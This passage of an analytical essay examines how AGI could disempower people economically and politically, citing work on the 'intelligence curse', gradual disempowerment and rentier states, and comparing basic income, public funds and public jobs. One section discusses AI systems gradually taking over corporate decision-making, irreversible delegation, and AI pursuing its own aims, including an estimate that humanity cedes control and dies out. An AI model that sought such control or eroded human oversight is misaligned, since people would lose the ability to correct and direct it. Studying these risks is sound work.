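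But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norwegians still work, and the government still needs their taxes. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can share out a windfall, but it isn't evidence of what happens when a democracy no longer needs its people at all, which has never occurred.

Qatar comes closer to not needing its citizens' work. Barnett and colleagues report that migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, while only citizens qualify for most welfare benefits. Citizens can retire at 50, and the minimum pension is more than $5,700 a month. Barnett and colleagues use Qatar as a hopeful picture of life after full automation, with AI doing the work that migrants do now.

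Qatar is also a monarchy, and its citizens live well but don't have much power over their government. This resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The migrants' position is also a problem for the disempowerment argument. They do nearly all the work, but this hasn't given them citizenship or a share of most benefits, probably because employers can replace any one of them and the state can send them home. Being needed as a group doesn't give people influence unless they can also organise, vote or refuse to work.

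### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power. AGI would remove the first reason, because an educated population would no longer produce anything that machines couldn't produce more cheaply. Governments would get their revenue from AI companies and have little financial reason to pay for schools, roads or unemployment benefits. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

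The reply to the idea that people will always want human teachers shows how this argument differs from the one about wages. Parents may well prefer a human teacher, but that preference creates no job if they have no income and the government gains nothing from educating their children.

The share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies may be worth watching. It averaged 11.5% across OECD countries in 2022, and a rise towards the share that oil states get from oil would be a warning sign, though not a very precise one, since Norway is a democracy with a share of 30%.

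Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state still needs human officials and soldiers, but AI and robots could replace those as well. AI also wouldn't run out, whereas oil runs out or loses its market, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them. Saudi Arabia is trying to diversify in this way, although a report from Harvard's Belfer Center cites estimates that the country has become more reliant on oil since 2016.

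The replacement of soldiers matters most, because it affects the threat that made Oman's ruler generous. Drago and Laine cite the change from bronze to iron as a precedent, drawing on the paper *Anarchy as Architect*. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron let rulers arm much of the population. Mass infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread out, and Drago and Laine report that economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could reverse this change by letting a few people command an army without soldiers. We can't infer from such an old precedent how far the reversal would go, but the precedent doesn't depend on the disputed statistics about oil.

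The same paper argues that countries can't freely choose how to treat their people. If neglecting them made a country stronger, its rivals might have to do the same or fall behind. For the past two centuries, the richest and most powerful countries have mostly been ones that educated their people and gave them some freedom. Drago and Laine see no guarantee that this will continue once human skills stop contributing to a country's strength.

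### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues claim more broadly that people influence institutions both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and without trying, because institutions can't run without them. A government can't treat people too badly if their sons and daughters serve in its army, and an official can refuse to carry out an order. Companies mostly make things people want, since consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the American economy. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence does more than elections to keep institutions useful to people, and that we overlook it because "we have never seen its absence".

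That also makes the claim hard to test. Oil removes only some of a state's dependence on its people, and outcomes vary widely among oil states. The claim is most convincing for armies and police forces, because many governments have fallen when their soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. It is less convincing for welfare. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, whose labour they hardly need. They do so largely because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old.

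The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment, introduced earlier for income, also applies to government and culture in Kulveit and colleagues' account.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People stay well off, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions | People can't afford food, land or energy, or companies stop supplying what they need |
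| Government | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and officials rely on it to apply them | The state treats people as a threat and governs them by rules they can't understand |
| Culture | People make more art and music than ever, but AI makes most of what they see and hear | Ideas spread even if they badly harm people, because AI systems pass them on |

Ideologies have often harmed their followers, but one that destroyed them also lost the people who spread it, which limited how far it could go. That limit would not apply to an ideology that AI systems could spread by themselves.

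### Losses that reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between companies, governments and public opinion can spread harm as well as limit it. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments, so a loss of influence in one area might meet resistance in another. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both policy and attitudes to smoking.

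With AI, the sequence might start in the economy. Companies that replace workers earn more, and some spend part of the money lobbying against limits on automation. The displaced workers can no longer strike and have less to give to a union or a campaign. Meanwhile, people get more of their news and advice from AI systems, which the same companies may own, so they find it harder to agree on what has gone wrong. If governments then leave automation alone, the companies grow further.

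Attempts to repair one loss can also make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can eat, but they depend entirely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. It could threaten to cut off a region that voted against it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's safety rests on the government continuing to serve them.

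Politics has also slowed automation so far. But California and China restricted robotaxis mainly to protect public safety, and neither gave up much economic output by doing so. A government that held back AI across its whole economy would lose far more, especially if its rivals did not do the same.

### Human owners or AI systems

If most people lost their influence, a small number of human owners could gain it. They might be the shareholders and managers of AI companies, landowners, or politicians who controlled the government's share of the income. This requires only that AI does what its owners want and that nobody makes them share. The outcome would resemble Equatorial Guinea's.

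AI systems themselves could gain the power only if the owners also let them make their decisions. Drago and Laine describe how this could happen inside a company. AI first replaces junior staff, then managers, because the work goes better without people interrupting it. Eventually the board notices that AI runs the company better than the chief executive, who forgets things and can't follow everything the company does. They call this last stage speculative, and think that long-term planning, taste and local knowledge could give human executives an advantage for years.

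This can happen even if owners don't like it. Suppose two investors start with $100 million each. One lets AI make every decision and earns 12% a year, while the other insists on approving each decision and earns 8% because approval takes time. After 20 years the first investor owns about two thirds of their combined wealth, and after 50 years 86%. The cautious investor has become much richer but controls a shrinking share of the economy. If they competed for the same customers, she might go out of business.

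This example depends on the 4-point cost of human approval. If approval cost nothing, or if the human investor sometimes caught an expensive mistake, AI would gain no advantage. There is some evidence of such pressure in software, where the company that doubled its output let AI take over much of the checking. The company delegated only a small task, though, and could quickly take it back.

Delegation becomes a loss of power when it can't be reversed. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers, but they remain in charge as long as they can dismiss those managers. They would lose control to AI if they could no longer tell whether it was serving them, or if taking decisions back would ruin them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions, because an instruction to beat the competition can be harmful when everyone gives it.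 But the owners would still receive the profits and could agree with each other to slow down. AI systems would hold power in a fuller sense only if they also pursued aims of their own, or if nobody could enforce such an agreement.

A commenter on LessWrong raises a related objection to *The Intelligence Curse*, that its scenario seems to assume AI becomes able to do every job yet isn't dangerous in itself. If such AI pursued its own aims, its owners might lose control before the slow political changes could happen. The researcher Andrew Critch, however, sees a 50% chance that humanity will slowly cede control to AGI and die out as a result, with most of the risk of ceding control falling between 2030 and 2040. Kulveit and colleagues quote this estimate, which is Critch's personal judgement.

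Drago and Laine want laws that forbid AI systems to own assets, hold shares or sit on company boards. These laws would keep property in human names, but they wouldn't stop a cautious investor's rival from approving whatever an AI system recommends.

### Living well without wages

Barnett and colleagues, who founded a company that aims to automate all work, accept that wages would probably collapse but expect most people to become far richer. People also get income from investments, property and the state. As countries have grown richer, they have spent more on people who can't easily work. Their social spending has risen from less than 10% of output in the early twentieth century to 15–35% today. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could pay each adult over $150,000 a year.

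For roughly 270 million adults, that would cost about $40 trillion a year, which is more than the country produces now but only about an eighth of what it would produce after tenfold growth. If AI made the economy that large, the country could easily afford a generous income for everyone, but it would be hard to get the owners of the new wealth to pay for it.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the rich could prevent redistribution. Campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote, and rich people haven't managed to abolish progressive taxes or the welfare state, although many would gain from doing so. This is good evidence about today's democracies, where most voters also work, pay taxes and can go on strike. It can't settle the point in dispute, which is whether redistribution would survive if voters lost those other sources of influence.

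They also expect that even a little capital will pay for a comfortable retirement. Someone with $20,000 in shares would have $200,000 if share prices rose tenfold, and a 4% return on that is $8,000 a year. That would be comfortable only if living costs fell a lot or the economy grew far more than tenfold. People with no savings would depend entirely on the state.

Owning property does not ensure that people keep their influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Small shareholders could likewise stay comfortable while others made the decisions. Property also depends on courts and police. They would normally protect small owners along with large ones, because a government that seized ordinary people's shares would alarm every other investor. But that protection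 weakens if a few large owners control the government and can exempt their own property.

Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that we already know how to support people who don't work. At any given time, most Americans don't have a job, because they are children, pensioners, students or carers, or for some other reason. Pensions, health care and free schooling support many of them, and more productive technology makes these programmes easier to afford. An editor's introduction to the essay adds that whether society will actually do this is a separate question.

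The optimistic case is strongest for citizens of rich democracies, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. A call-centre agent in Manila who loses her job to an American company's AI system can't vote for a share of the company's profits. The company may have no office in the Philippines, which would make it hard for the government there to tax. Like a migrant worker in Qatar, she could live beside enormous wealth, or help to create it, without any right to it.

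### Basic income, shared ownership and full employment

A basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work, while shared ownership gives people a claim on the profits of AI. Drago and Laine suggest that the government put shares in highly automated companies into a public fund that pays dividends. The government could also give shares to each citizen, which supporters call universal basic capital.

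In *On AI* (2026), Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, opposes making any of these the main answer to job losses and calls for full employment. He objects that equal payments take away money that could create jobs and do not account for the purpose and social contact people find in work, the amount of useful work that needs doing, or workers' power. Irwin and Brown quote his argument that "tighter job markets give workers options", including more job offers and better pay.

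Sperling's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* proposes that the government use revenue from AI to fund or subsidise millions of jobs that help other people, including care for disabled and elderly people, early education, and support for people leaving prison. American schools, for example, have only one psychologist for every 1,127 pupils. Twenty million such jobs at $75,000 each would cost $1.5 trillion a year. Sperling estimates that the full package, including child payments, wage bonuses and help for displaced workers, would cost about $1 trillion less than basic income proposals, which come to over $3 trillion. Congressman Greg Casar makes a similar proposal in The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026).

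The table compares how far each policy protects people's income and their bargaining power.

| Policy | Income | Bargaining power while employers need people | Bargaining power once AI can do all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | For everyone, while the government keeps paying | Some, because people can refuse bad jobs | Votes only |
| Public fund | For everyone, if it pays dividends | Some, for the same reason | Votes, and through them a say in the companies the fund owns |
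| Shares for each citizen | For everyone who keeps them | Some, for the same reason | Votes, and a small say as shareholders |
| Public jobs | For people who take one | More, because employers have to compete with the public job | Votes, and perhaps the ability to organise at work |

Sperling's plan increases workers' bargaining power most while employers still need people. If the government offers care jobs at $25 an hour, a warehouse that pays $18 has to raise its pay or lose staff. The warehouse may buy robots instead, as it might after a rise in the minimum wage. But unlike a minimum wage, the public programme offers the displaced worker another job.

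Sperling designed the plan for a future in which AI causes severe job losses without ending most human work. Its twenty million jobs would employ about one in eight American workers, enough for everyone Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace over a decade. They would be far too few if AI could do everything. Offering all 164 million workers a job at $75,000 would cost about $12 trillion a year.

After AGI, a public job would be much like a basic income with duties. If a carer went on strike, the government could have a robot do her work, unless families insisted on a person. It could also dismiss her for her politics, which is easier than denying one person a payment that everybody else gets. Sperling's preference for work would then have to be justified by the sense of purpose and social contact that a job provides, because the job would no longer give her much power.

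Shared ownership could do more at that stage, but individual shares and a public fund have opposite weaknesses. People can sell individual shares. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and a few oligarchs came to own much of the economy. A public fund prevents this because nobody can sell their part of it. But its income goes directly to the government, as oil revenue does in a rentier state, and the same would be true if the government owned the compute itself. Norway's voters can remove a government that misuses their fund, but people in Equatorial Guinea can't remove theirs.

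The automation tax could pay for any of these policies, but taxes and dividends both depend on a government willing to collect and distribute the money. Drago and Laine therefore also want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. They expect this to keep people competitive only for a time, during which people could use their remaining economic leverage to acquire property and strengthen democratic institutions. Companies would have little reason to cooperate wherever full automation was cheaper, so a government would probably have to pay them to do so or require it by law.
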